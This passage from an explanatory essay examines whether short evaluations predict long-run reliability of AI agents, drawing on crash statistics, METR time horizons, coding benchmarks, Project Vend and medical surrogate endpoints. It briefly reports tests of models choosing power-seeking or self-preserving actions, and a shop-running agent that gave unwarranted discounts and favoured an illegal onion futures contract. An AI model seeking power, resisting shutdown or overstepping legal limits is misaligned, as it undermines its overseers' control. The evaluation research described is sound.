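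The figure for serious crashes is less certain than the one for all injuries because it is based on only about three crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only after obtaining a police report, so late reports could change the total. Even if the count doubled to six, the reduction would still be about 90%.

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles they calculated were needed. One death would be weak evidence of a lower death rate, since a fleet with the human rate would have one or none about 20% of the time. The national rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving because it includes motorways and country roads.

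Waymo might need only about twice as many miles if its cars are as good at avoiding deaths as they are at avoiding injuries. Over 580 million miles, human drivers would cause about 6.3 deaths on average, with only a 5% chance of two or fewer. A fleet with an 80% lower death rate would have an 87% chance of two or fewer, so it would probably pass the test.

Waymo collects and publishes these figures itself, but they have some independent support. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used federal crash reports and state police records. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives the results for about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% below. The difference in police-reportable crashes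 varied a lot by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in these cities is therefore strong. It applies to the mix of software versions that drove those miles, on those streets, with almost no snow. A developer with a new car and 200 test drives can't use Waymo's record to support safety claims about that car without evidence that the two systems are alike.

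### Starting from prior evidence

Existing evidence about the agent can reduce the amount of testing needed. The owner may have reviewed the agent's design, seen the vendor's record with other products, or confirmed that the bank blocks payments to unknown accounts. The owner can use Bayes' rule to combine this evidence with the clean test. To do so, they must first use the evidence to assign a probability to every possible error rate, which few people can do honestly.

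*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the view that safety claims are rarely certain, so expert judgement will continue to matter. In conservative Bayesian inference, the expert states only a limited belief, and the analyst fills in the rest as pessimistically as that belief allows.

Suppose the owner is 90% confident that the agent's rate of serious errors is at most one in a million, and has no view about how the other 10% is spread over higher rates. The analyst assigns the 90% to a rate of exactly one in a million, the worst that the owner's belief allows. The other 10% goes to whichever rate makes the prediction worst, which is one low enough for the agent to pass the test without an error but high enough to cause serious errors afterwards. A very high rate would make the prediction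 less pessimistic, because the agent would have made errors during the test.

| Evidence so far | Lowest chance that the next 36,500 tasks are clean |
|---|---|
| The owner's belief, with no test | 86.8% |
| The same belief and 200 clean tasks | 87.1% |
| The same belief and 36,500 clean tasks | 93.9% |

Without the prior belief, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gave a 0.5% chance of a year without failures after 200 tasks. With it, the chance is at least 87%, but almost all of the increase comes from the belief rather than the test. An owner who was only 50% confident would start with a lower bound of about 48%. The method keeps the owner from making optimistic assumptions about the unstated part of the belief, but it offers no protection if the stated part is wrong.

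Littlewood and Strigini made much the same objection to Bayesian methods in general. To reach a median of a million hours without failure after only a thousand hours of testing, an observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. They asked where such a strong belief could come from. If a development method has produced n successful products out of n, and nothing else is known about it, they put the chance that the next product succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, far below the confidence that a one-in-a-million claim requires. The earlier products also have to resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

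Prior evidence is most useful when it concerns a specific cause of failure. If the bank refuses every payment to an account the bookkeeper hasn't approved, the owner has good reason to expect few payments to fraudsters, even if the test was short. But the bank's check wouldn't stop duplicate payments to approved suppliers.

### Forecasting from the worst cases in a sample

A pass or fail result doesn't show how likely a failure was. Two prompts may both get a safe answer from a language model, though one would get a dangerous answer once in a hundred attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, uses these differences to forecast failures that don't occur in a test.

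A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query, or by calculating the model's probability of giving a particular harmful answer. In a large deployment, most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The method estimates how high these will be in a set of queries larger than the one tested.

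1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in the test.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

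The straight line means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. In base-10 logarithms, −log p falls from 4 to 3, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by three quarters. The next two increases take it to 2.25 and then to about 1.69, so the forecast is about 0.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000.

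Jones and colleagues chose this line because extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest results in a sample, predicts it for many kinds of distribution. They tested it on Claude models with queries for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

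The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 in base-10 logarithms). A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. When Jones and colleagues used 1,000 test queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole deployment, the average error was a factor of about 20.

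They also tested whether different developer instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. For some questions, no instruction in the test set made the bad choice more likely than not. On those questions, the forecast of the bad choice's highest probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

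These forecasts are useful for deciding where to look next, but an error of a factor of 20 or 50 is too large when approving a system with a strict safety target. The forecasts also depend heavily on the ten highest scores, which vary between test sets. Jones and colleagues checked deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas real models may answer billions of queries. They drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the results don't cover users who change their behaviour or attackers who learn from failed attempts.

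A deeper objection to forecasting is that some failures give no warning. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that ordinary software often fails on specific combinations of inputs, without getting gradually worse as it approaches them. A language model's failures are easier to forecast because its answers have probabilities, but an agent also relies on ordinary software to read files and send payments.

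The owner could try a small version of the method by running each of the 200 invoices 100 times in a copy of the accounts. If one invoice led to a wrong payment in three of its 100 runs, the owner would have found a failure that a single run of that invoice would miss about 97% of the time. But all 20,000 runs could finish without a wrong payment even if the agent always pays forged invoices with a particular layout, as long as none of the 200 has that layout.

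## Whether success on short tasks adds up to success on long ones

The third premise of the inference is that an agent that succeeds on short tasks will also succeed on long ones. The owner tested 200 separate invoices, but in the year's books a wrong balance in January carries through to December.

### Multiplying the stages

Suppose a task has n independent stages, the agent passes each with probability p, and a single failure ruins the whole task. The agent then completes the task with probability pⁿ. For twenty stages at 95% each, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Because of this effect, which evaluators call error compounding, an agent with the same 95% score as the owner's would fail most tasks of this kind, even if the twentieth stage were no harder than the first.

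Compounding also makes small improvements valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a run of about 69 steps half the time. An agent that gets 99.9% right completes a run of about 693 steps just as often. A short test can easily miss this tenfold difference, because over 200 single steps the first agent would make about two errors and the second probably none.

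The formula assumes that p stays constant, that stages fail independently, that every stage is necessary and that the agent never repairs a mistake. If an agent passes 95% of stages at the first attempt and then repairs four in five of its failures, it passes 99% of stages overall, and its chance of completing twenty stages rises from 36% to 82%. A score that counts only first attempts would be the same with or without the repairs.

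### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure a model's time horizon, METR finds out how long each task takes skilled people, by timing them or by estimating, and runs an agent on each task several times. It then fits a curve to the agent's success rate:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR reports h as the 50% horizon and uses the same curve to estimate an 80% horizon.

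METR's original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, has 228. On that version, METR put the 50% horizon at 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, though a correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In May, METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

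METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a 50% horizon, evaluators need both tasks that the agent usually completes and tasks that it often fails. If an agent completes nearly everything in the suite, its estimated horizon depends on a few failures among the longest tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve beyond them. A large difference between two reported horizons could then come from one or two tasks.

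The tasks also leave out much ordinary work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, notes that METR could score all of them automatically and that none required the agent to deal with other agents. Closing a company's books, for example, involves chasing suppliers for missing invoices and making some judgements that no program can check.

### Testing the half-life model

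Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for the fall in success. Perhaps each agent has a constant hazard rate for every minute that a person would need. Its chance of success on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

so the 50% horizon h is a half-life, as with radioactive atoms. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

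This model predicts that if the 50% horizon is h, the 80% horizon should be h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32h. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The prediction was much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon on the original suite was about 289 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27.

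A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce this gap even if the hazard rate is constant within each task. For example, the agent might have a half-life of 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40% (these figures are invented).

| Length of task | Success on the easier 60% | Success on the harder 40% | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 83% | 0.1% | 50% |

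The averages match both of METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5. Success falls quickly at first because the agent fails the harder tasks as soon as they reach a moderate length. After that it falls slowly, because nearly all the remaining successes are on easier tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord abandoned the constant hazard rate for a different reason. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the scale and k determines how the hazard rate changes. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Ord was convinced because k was below 1 for every model. It was typically about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

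With k at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 44 minutes, closer to the measured 27 minutes. Ord had expected this model to have an unusually low k and was puzzled that its estimated k was similar to those of other models. He also warned that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, yet the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. Someone who needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time therefore can't learn much from either curve.

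Whether the hazard rate really falls within a task matters to the owner. If it does, an agent that has closed six months of accounts correctly is less likely to fail in the next six than it was in the first six. If the apparent fall comes from mixing easy and hard tasks, the six good months are mainly evidence that this company's books are easy.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curve can't distinguish these cases. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Claude Opus 4.5, a mixture of tasks can reproduce the curve exactly, whether the hazard rate stays constant within every task or rises within every task. The same is true of any Weibull curve with k below 1, so Ord's second conclusion doesn't follow from the fit.

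Running the same task repeatedly can help test whether the hazard rate is constant. If it is, two successes in a row on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task of the same kind, because doubling the length squares the chance of success. The same holds for a mix of easy and hard tasks, provided the mix is the same at every length. Four successes in a row should then be as likely as one success on a task four times as long, so the 50% horizon for passing four runs should be a quarter of the horizon for one. A falling hazard rate would make the four-run horizon shorter still. Zhao cites a preprint in which Alfredo Merlet Echavarría found that the four-run horizon was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4.

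Zhao's own analysis of METR's runs found no clear sign of a falling hazard rate in any model. For the five strongest models on the original suite, runs from separate batches were inconsistent with a constant or falling rate. On the newer suite, this was true of three of the five models that Zhao could test in the same way. But when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, the inconsistency disappeared for all ten of the strongest models.

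This weakens the case for a falling hazard rate but doesn't establish a rising one. As tasks get longer, their difficulty for agents may grow faster than the time people need to complete them, which would look the same in the data as a rising hazard rate. METR never runs the same task at several lengths, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The horizon residual

Evaluators can learn more by running the same long task both stage by stage and straight through. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose comparing the two results in four steps.

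1. Divide the task into stages that someone can check, and prepare a correct starting point for each.
2. Run the agent on each stage from its starting point to estimate its success rate qᵢ.
3. Multiply these rates to predict success on the whole task.
4. Run the whole task without resets and compare the observed success rate with the prediction.

The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of the predicted rate divided by the observed rate. In their example, an agent has to make four repairs to a program and succeeds at each 80% of the time when it starts from correct code. The prediction is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the agent completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41. (The unit is the nat, used for natural logarithms.)

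The agent therefore does about four times worse than compounding alone would predict. A residual of zero would mean the short results added up as expected, and a negative one would mean the agent did better on the whole task than expected from its results on the separate stages. Peng and colleagues also show how to split the residual between stages by comparing each qᵢ with the agent's success at that stage during complete runs. This shows where the shortfall appears, although an error at the first repair may not cause a failure until the third.

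Estimating a residual precisely takes many runs. With 50 independent trials of each stage and 50 of the whole task, the paper's approximate formula gives a 95% range of about 0.5 to 2.3 for the residual in the example, which means the agent could be doing anywhere from less than twice to nearly ten times as badly as predicted.

The result also depends on the starting points. A checkpoint may reveal where a fault lies, which the agent would otherwise have had to find. The agent may also solve the first stage in a legitimate way that doesn't fit the prepared start of the second. Peng and colleagues accept that two reasonable sets of checkpoints could give residuals with opposite signs, in which case evaluators should report the range and draw no firm conclusion.

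The owner could have the agent close each month of the year's books from a ledger that a bookkeeper has corrected, then have it close all twelve months in one run. If it closed 95% of months correctly from corrected ledgers, compounding that rate over twelve months would predict a 54% chance of a correct year.

### Clean starts and inherited work

Two coding benchmarks from 2026 make this kind of comparison. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) contains 304 bugs from 54 Python projects, grouped into 100 chains of related bugs. Nearly every chain has three bugs. In one condition, the agent starts each bug from code in which the project's developers have correctly fixed the earlier ones. In another, it starts from code containing its own attempted fixes for the earlier bugs, with a fresh conversation each time.

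Across seven models and three ways of managing the conversation, the agents fixed 58.9% of bugs from clean starts and 36.5% on inherited code. The later bugs weren't harder in themselves. From clean starts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fixed 61% of first bugs, 70% of second and 76% of third. On inherited code, it fixed 63%, 41% and 28%.

Usually the agent had changed too little, editing only the files named in the bug report and leaving out supporting changes that the next fix needed. The standard version of the agent failed to fix some later bugs when working on inherited code, but solved 48% of those bugs from a clean start. Some of these differences would have arisen by luck, since an agent that can solve a bug only sometimes will often pass one attempt and fail another. The fall in average success is therefore firmer evidence of harm.

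Success on whole chains fell much less. The agents solved every bug in 20.0% of chains from clean starts and in 17.0% when they inherited their own work. Taking 20.0% as the prediction gives a horizon residual of about 0.16. The drop is probably smaller because bad inherited code mostly affects chains in which the agent has already failed a bug, and those chains already count as failures.

So the short results predicted the success rate for whole chains quite well but badly overstated how many later bugs the agents would fix. The rate for whole chains is the right comparison for the owner if one uncorrected error makes the annual accounts useless. If a bookkeeper can fix a few bad months, the number of later months the agent gets wrong matters more.

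Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which one strong model had solved more than half the bugs from clean starts, so the chains are easier than ordinary maintenance. They are also short, whereas maintenance can continue for years.

*SWE-Milestone* (2026) tests agents on larger pieces of work. Its 98 milestones come from the histories of seven projects in five programming languages, and later milestones depend on earlier ones. According to Peng and colleagues, agents scored about 80% or higher when they started each milestone from the project's own code, but the best score was 38% when they had to keep building on their own code.

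Compounding failures could explain much of that drop. If a milestone succeeds only when the agent gets it and three earlier ones right, an 80% success rate on each gives a 41% chance of success overall. This explanation is less convincing for one agent's result on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where the score fell from 93% to 21%. Compounding alone would cause a fall that large only over about 22 milestones in a row, and the projects average 14. To measure how much of a drop compounding leaves unexplained, evaluators would have to multiply the separate scores along each project's chain of dependencies.

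### Why later steps go wrong

Sinha and colleagues looked for the cause using a task that required almost no working out. They gave each model a list of common words paired with numbers. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Most models got the first turn right nearly every time. But without written reasoning, even the best of the small and medium-sized models they tested had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

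Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, so the models did worse than a constant p would predict. The transcript might have become too long for the models to handle, or their earlier mistakes might have led to new ones. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong.

Both explanations were partly right. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was correct. The largest models stayed nearly perfect with a correct history but became less accurate as the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. A model trained to produce likely continuations of text may continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

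Qwen3 models that reason before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete longer runs. When Sinha and colleagues put all the additions into a single turn, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy. If the error rate were constant, that would be about one mistake in 10,000 steps. But the task is artificial, and success at it wouldn't show that an agent can manage a real project.

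In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) attributes worsening performance to the number of steps rather than the length of the text. Mittal tested nine models on simple tasks with exact answers, such as tracking account balances over a series of operations. One condition gave the model one instruction per turn and kept the full transcript. Another trimmed the transcript, and a third put every instruction into a single message.

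When Mittal trimmed the transcript, success fell faster as tasks got longer. Putting everything into one message left the rate of decline about the same. Mittal concludes that long text can't be the main cause of the decline, and that trimming transcripts, which many companies do to save money, is likely to backfire.

This conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Trimming a transcript also removes information that the agent may need, and that loss could have outweighed any benefit. Mittal's models are also old, and the projections to longer tasks don't follow from the stated formula. A reliability of 0.61 per step gives about a 2% chance of completing eight steps, but Mittal reports 42%. Averaging over strong and weak models might explain the higher figure, for the same reason that mixed tasks bend METR's curve.

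Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced self-conditioning, which seems to contradict Mittal. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on what the removed text contained. A model adding up numbers needs only the latest total, so dropping its old answers removes errors and loses little useful information. An agent partway through a complicated repair may need the record of why it rejected an earlier approach.

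Results from coding are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. When Jin and colleagues had agents summarise their earlier work, success on inherited code was 40% lower than from clean starts, compared with 33% lower when agents kept the full record. Peng and colleagues report that in SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long programming tasks, none of the 71 runs in which the agent condensed its transcript succeeded, while 8.9% of the others did. This doesn't show that condensing caused the failures, because agents that are already struggling may produce longer transcripts and need to condense them more often.

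*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes between the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can handle at once, and what a system remembers between steps. An agent that keeps good notes can work through a long task with a short transcript. Whether steps or text cause the decline in performance on longer tasks therefore depends on whether the notes preserve what later steps need.

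Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, add that evaluators should measure a task's length by the fewest actions that would complete it. Otherwise, a short task would count as long if an agent repeated a failed action 50 times. In more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, they found that bad plans and forgotten information made up a larger share of failures as tasks grew longer. An AI judge classified the failures after reading each run. Its labels agreed well with a human's on 40 runs, but they describe how the agent failed and don't establish the cause.

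### Agents that recover

Agents can also do better on a long task than their performance on its separate stages would suggest, because they may have time to notice and fix mistakes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave seven models 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Each agent started with a working but poor solution, such as slow code, and improved it through repeated experiments. An automatic check scored each version.

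When a change made the result worse, agents often undid the damage. Li and colleagues scored agents on how much of the lost score they regained and how quickly, and the models averaged between 32% and 71%. At the end of a run, they had kept between 80% and 99% of the best score they had reached. In this kind of work a bad step wastes some time but rarely ruins the task, so multiplying the success rates of all the steps would greatly understate how well the agents perform.

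The automatic check makes recovery much easier, since an agent can see at once that its last change was a mistake and return to an earlier version. Bookkeeping has a few such checks. If the agent mistypes an amount, the ledger won't match the bank statement at the end of the month. But if it records a repair as an investment, the totals will still agree, and nobody may notice until the audit.

ChainSWE also has a few cases in which agents beat the prediction. When GPT-5.5 summarised its earlier work, it solved 25% of whole chains on inherited code, compared with 23% from clean starts. Jin and colleagues suggest that a correct earlier fix can leave helpful context for the next one. That is plausible, but a difference of two chains in 100 could easily be chance. Keeping the conversation between bugs raised the model's average success from 42% to 47%, which is better evidence that memory of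 earlier work helped it. The other six models gained little or nothing.

People may be better than agents at correcting their earlier mistakes. In METR's data, people completed about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would complete only about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight times as long, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested this explanation, but he also noted that METR pooled people of different abilities, which would flatten the curve of success rate against task length in the same way as pooling easy and hard tasks.

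### Running a business for months

Some of the longest continuous tests have agents run a small business. Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs introduced in 2025, simulates a vending machine business in which an agent orders stock, sets prices and pays daily fees. Each decision is simple, and the best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for example because it misread a delivery date or forgot an order. The agents rarely recovered from these failures.

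Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and the point at which the transcript filled the model's context window. This is further evidence that the length of the text alone doesn't explain the breakdowns, although a model can still lose track of information in a transcript that fits.

Vending-Bench 2, from November 2025, runs for a simulated year and starts the agent with $500. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. The company estimates that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000. Later models can therefore keep a simple business going for a simulated year, but the final balance doesn't show whether the shortfall comes from compounding errors or from a poor strategy from the first day. To find out, evaluators would have to restart the agent from well-run businesses at several points in the year and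 measure how it did from each.

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also tried this with a small real shop, in Project Vend. In the first phase, in spring 2025, a Claude model ran the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. It sold some goods below cost and gave discounts to staff who asked for them. By the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the business had newer models, better tools for tracking stock and customers, and stricter procedures for quoting prices, and few weeks still ended in a loss.

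The agents still made serious errors of judgement. They favoured signing a contract that fixed the price of onions for later delivery, until a member of staff pointed out that US law bans onion futures. Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures together, so the results don't show which changes caused the improvement. They also don't show how the agents would have done alone, because people were still there to stop mistakes like the onion contract.

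## When an early outcome can stand in for a later one

The fourth premise of the inference is that early outcomes, such as correct ledger entries, track later ones, such as a clean audit. A surrogate outcome is an early, measurable outcome used in place of a later one that matters more. Medical researchers often use surrogates because trials that measure survival can take many years, but some of these surrogates have failed badly.

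### Drugs that improved the surrogate and raised deaths

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, in which a chamber contracts before it has filled with blood. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. Doctors therefore expected drugs that suppressed the extra beats to save lives.

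The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports on 1,498 patients who had had a heart attack within the past two years and had at least six extra beats an hour. Of these, 755 took encainide or flecainide and 743 took a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial after following patients for an average of ten months. Patients on the drugs were 3.6 times as likely to die of a disturbed heart rhythm (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9) and 2.5 times as likely to die of any cause (1.6 to 4.5).

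Encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra heartbeats, so both drugs would have looked successful in a study that measured only those beats. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that rhythm disturbances and interruptions of the heart's blood supply were about equally common in both groups, but killed more of the patients on the drugs. A second trial, of a third drug, also ended early because more patients on the drug died.

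Doctors may then have applied the result of CAST too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they often extended it to patients with other heart diseases, whom the trial hadn't studied. External validity matters as much for evidence against a surrogate as for evidence in favor of one.

### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the year CAST's researchers stopped giving patients those two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required that a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the early outcome should also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the final one. He turned this into a condition that researchers can check against data. Once we know the early outcome, the treatment must tell us nothing more about the final outcome:

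h(t | S, x) = h(t | S).

Here x is the treatment, S is the patient's record of the early outcome up to time t, and h is the hazard rate for the final outcome, such as death. The early outcome must also help predict the final one, because otherwise a difference in S would not be evidence of a difference in deaths.

A correlation between the two outcomes is not enough to meet this condition. In an invented example, a drug stops extra heartbeats in most patients but also, through some other mechanism, adds ten percentage points to everyone's risk of death.

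| Group | Share whose extra beats stop | Deaths if they stop | Deaths if they continue | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 20% | 5% | 15% | 13% |
| Drug | 80% | 15% | 25% | 17% |

In both groups, patients whose extra beats stop are much less likely to die. But the drug raises deaths from 13% to 17%, when someone who knew only the placebo group's death rates would expect it to cut them to 7%. Prentice's condition fails because, among patients whose extra beats stop, 5% die on the placebo and 15% die on the drug.

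A correlation can also come from a common cause. If a badly damaged heart produces both extra beats and early death, stopping the beats won't repair the damage. Tidy ledgers may correlate with clean audits because careful bookkeepers both keep tidy ledgers and read the contracts, but an agent might keep a tidy ledger without reading any contracts.

Whether something is a good surrogate also depends on which treatments people are comparing. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when researchers compare blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when they compare cholesterol drugs. Similarly, the share of correct ledger entries might predict which of two bookkeepers will have the cleaner audit, but fail to predict this for a bookkeeper and an agent that make different kinds of mistakes.

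Molenberghs (2002) notes that the condition is hard to verify. Researchers need data on both the early and the final outcome, but they use a surrogate to avoid waiting for the final one. A small trial may also fail to detect a harmful side effect, which would make a bad surrogate look acceptable.

### The surrogate index

A single early measure may miss some of the ways a treatment affects the late outcome. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang therefore proposed combining several early measures into a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the late outcome based on past data.

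Suppose an accounting firm wants to know whether the agent will reduce the cost of correcting its clients' books at the annual audit. It randomly assigns new clients to the agent or to a bookkeeper. It also has old records that cover both the first month and the audit. The firm would proceed in four steps.

1. Use the old records to find the average audit cost for each combination of first-month results.
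2. Record the first-month results of the new clients.
3. Give each new client the average cost that went with its results in the old records.
4. Compare the average predicted cost in the two groups.

The figures in this table are invented.

| Results after one month | Average audit cost in old records | Share of agent's clients | Share of bookkeeper's clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger matches the bank, no supplier complaints | $200 | 70% | 50% |
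| Ledger matches the bank, some complaints | $800 | 10% | 20% |
| Ledger doesn't match, no complaints | $1,000 | 15% | 20% |
| Ledger doesn't match, some complaints | $2,000 | 5% | 10% |
| Average predicted cost | | $470 | $660 |

After one month, the firm estimates that the agent will save $190 per client at the audit. The index is μ(s) = E[Y | S = s], the average late outcome Y among past cases with early results s. The estimated effect is the difference in average μ(S) between the two groups.

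*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. The first is that the two groups have no hidden differences, which random assignment ensures. The second is Prentice's condition, applied to all the early measures together. The third, comparability, is that the same early results predict the same late outcome in the old records and in the new experiment. A change in the tax rules could make the third assumption false.

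If the agent tends to record repairs as investments, it violates the second condition. This mistake wouldn't change how well the books match the bank's records or how many clients complain. But if it added $300 to the average audit cost, the agent's clients would pay an average of $770, which is $110 more than the bookkeeper's clients.

Adding more early measures makes it less likely that an effect will bypass them all, but it doesn't remove factors that influence both the early measures and the later outcome. People with plenty of free time, for example, may use an online service more this week and also be more likely to stay for a year. An index based on their records would then exaggerate the long-run benefit of a change that gets everyone to use the service more. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such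 a change could even increase short-term use but reduce the number of people who stay, a reversal statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

The index has done well in at least one test against a known result. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index's estimates with the actual effect of a treatment on a business's revenue over 18 months, and after the first month the two were indistinguishable. Using customers' revenue from the first one to six months to choose whom to treat brought no detectable improvement over the existing policy.

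Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They note that the comparison of targeting policies in that study had little statistical power, so it could have missed a difference between targeting by the index and targeting by actual long-term revenue. They also cite a 21-month experiment on the number of advertisements at Pandora, an internet radio service. Researchers there tried many ways of estimating the long-term effect from ordinary usage records. The estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

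Most of the experts would rather learn the relation between early and late outcomes from past experiments. This helps with factors that affect both outcomes, but chance differences between the groups can still mislead. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, its early and late results will both look better, so even experiments on changes with no effect will show a link between the two. Analysts can deal with this by randomly splitting the users in each experiment in half, then comparing the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other. But they need at least as many long experiments as the index has measures, and few platforms have enough.

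### Advertisements at Google

Online companies usually judge a change with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old version or the new one. Most tests last no more than a few weeks. Showing more ads can raise revenue in that time, but over several months users may learn to ignore them. If the extra ads raise revenue by 5% at first and users gradually become 8% less likely to click, revenue ends up about 3% lower than before (1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966).

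Running the test for longer isn't enough to isolate this learning. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found that seasonal changes and updates to Google's systems could easily obscure it. They tried and failed to correct for these disturbances with statistical models, then solved the problem by changing the experiment.

The first solution was to show both groups the same version for a period at the end. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had seen in the preceding months. But nobody got a result until the treatment ended.

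Their second solution gave results while the experiment was still running. Alongside the group that saw the new version for months, they ran another group that saw it for only one day. They picked a new one-day group each day from people who normally saw the old version. Both groups saw the same advertisements that day, but only one had months of experience with them, so the difference between the groups measured what users had learned.

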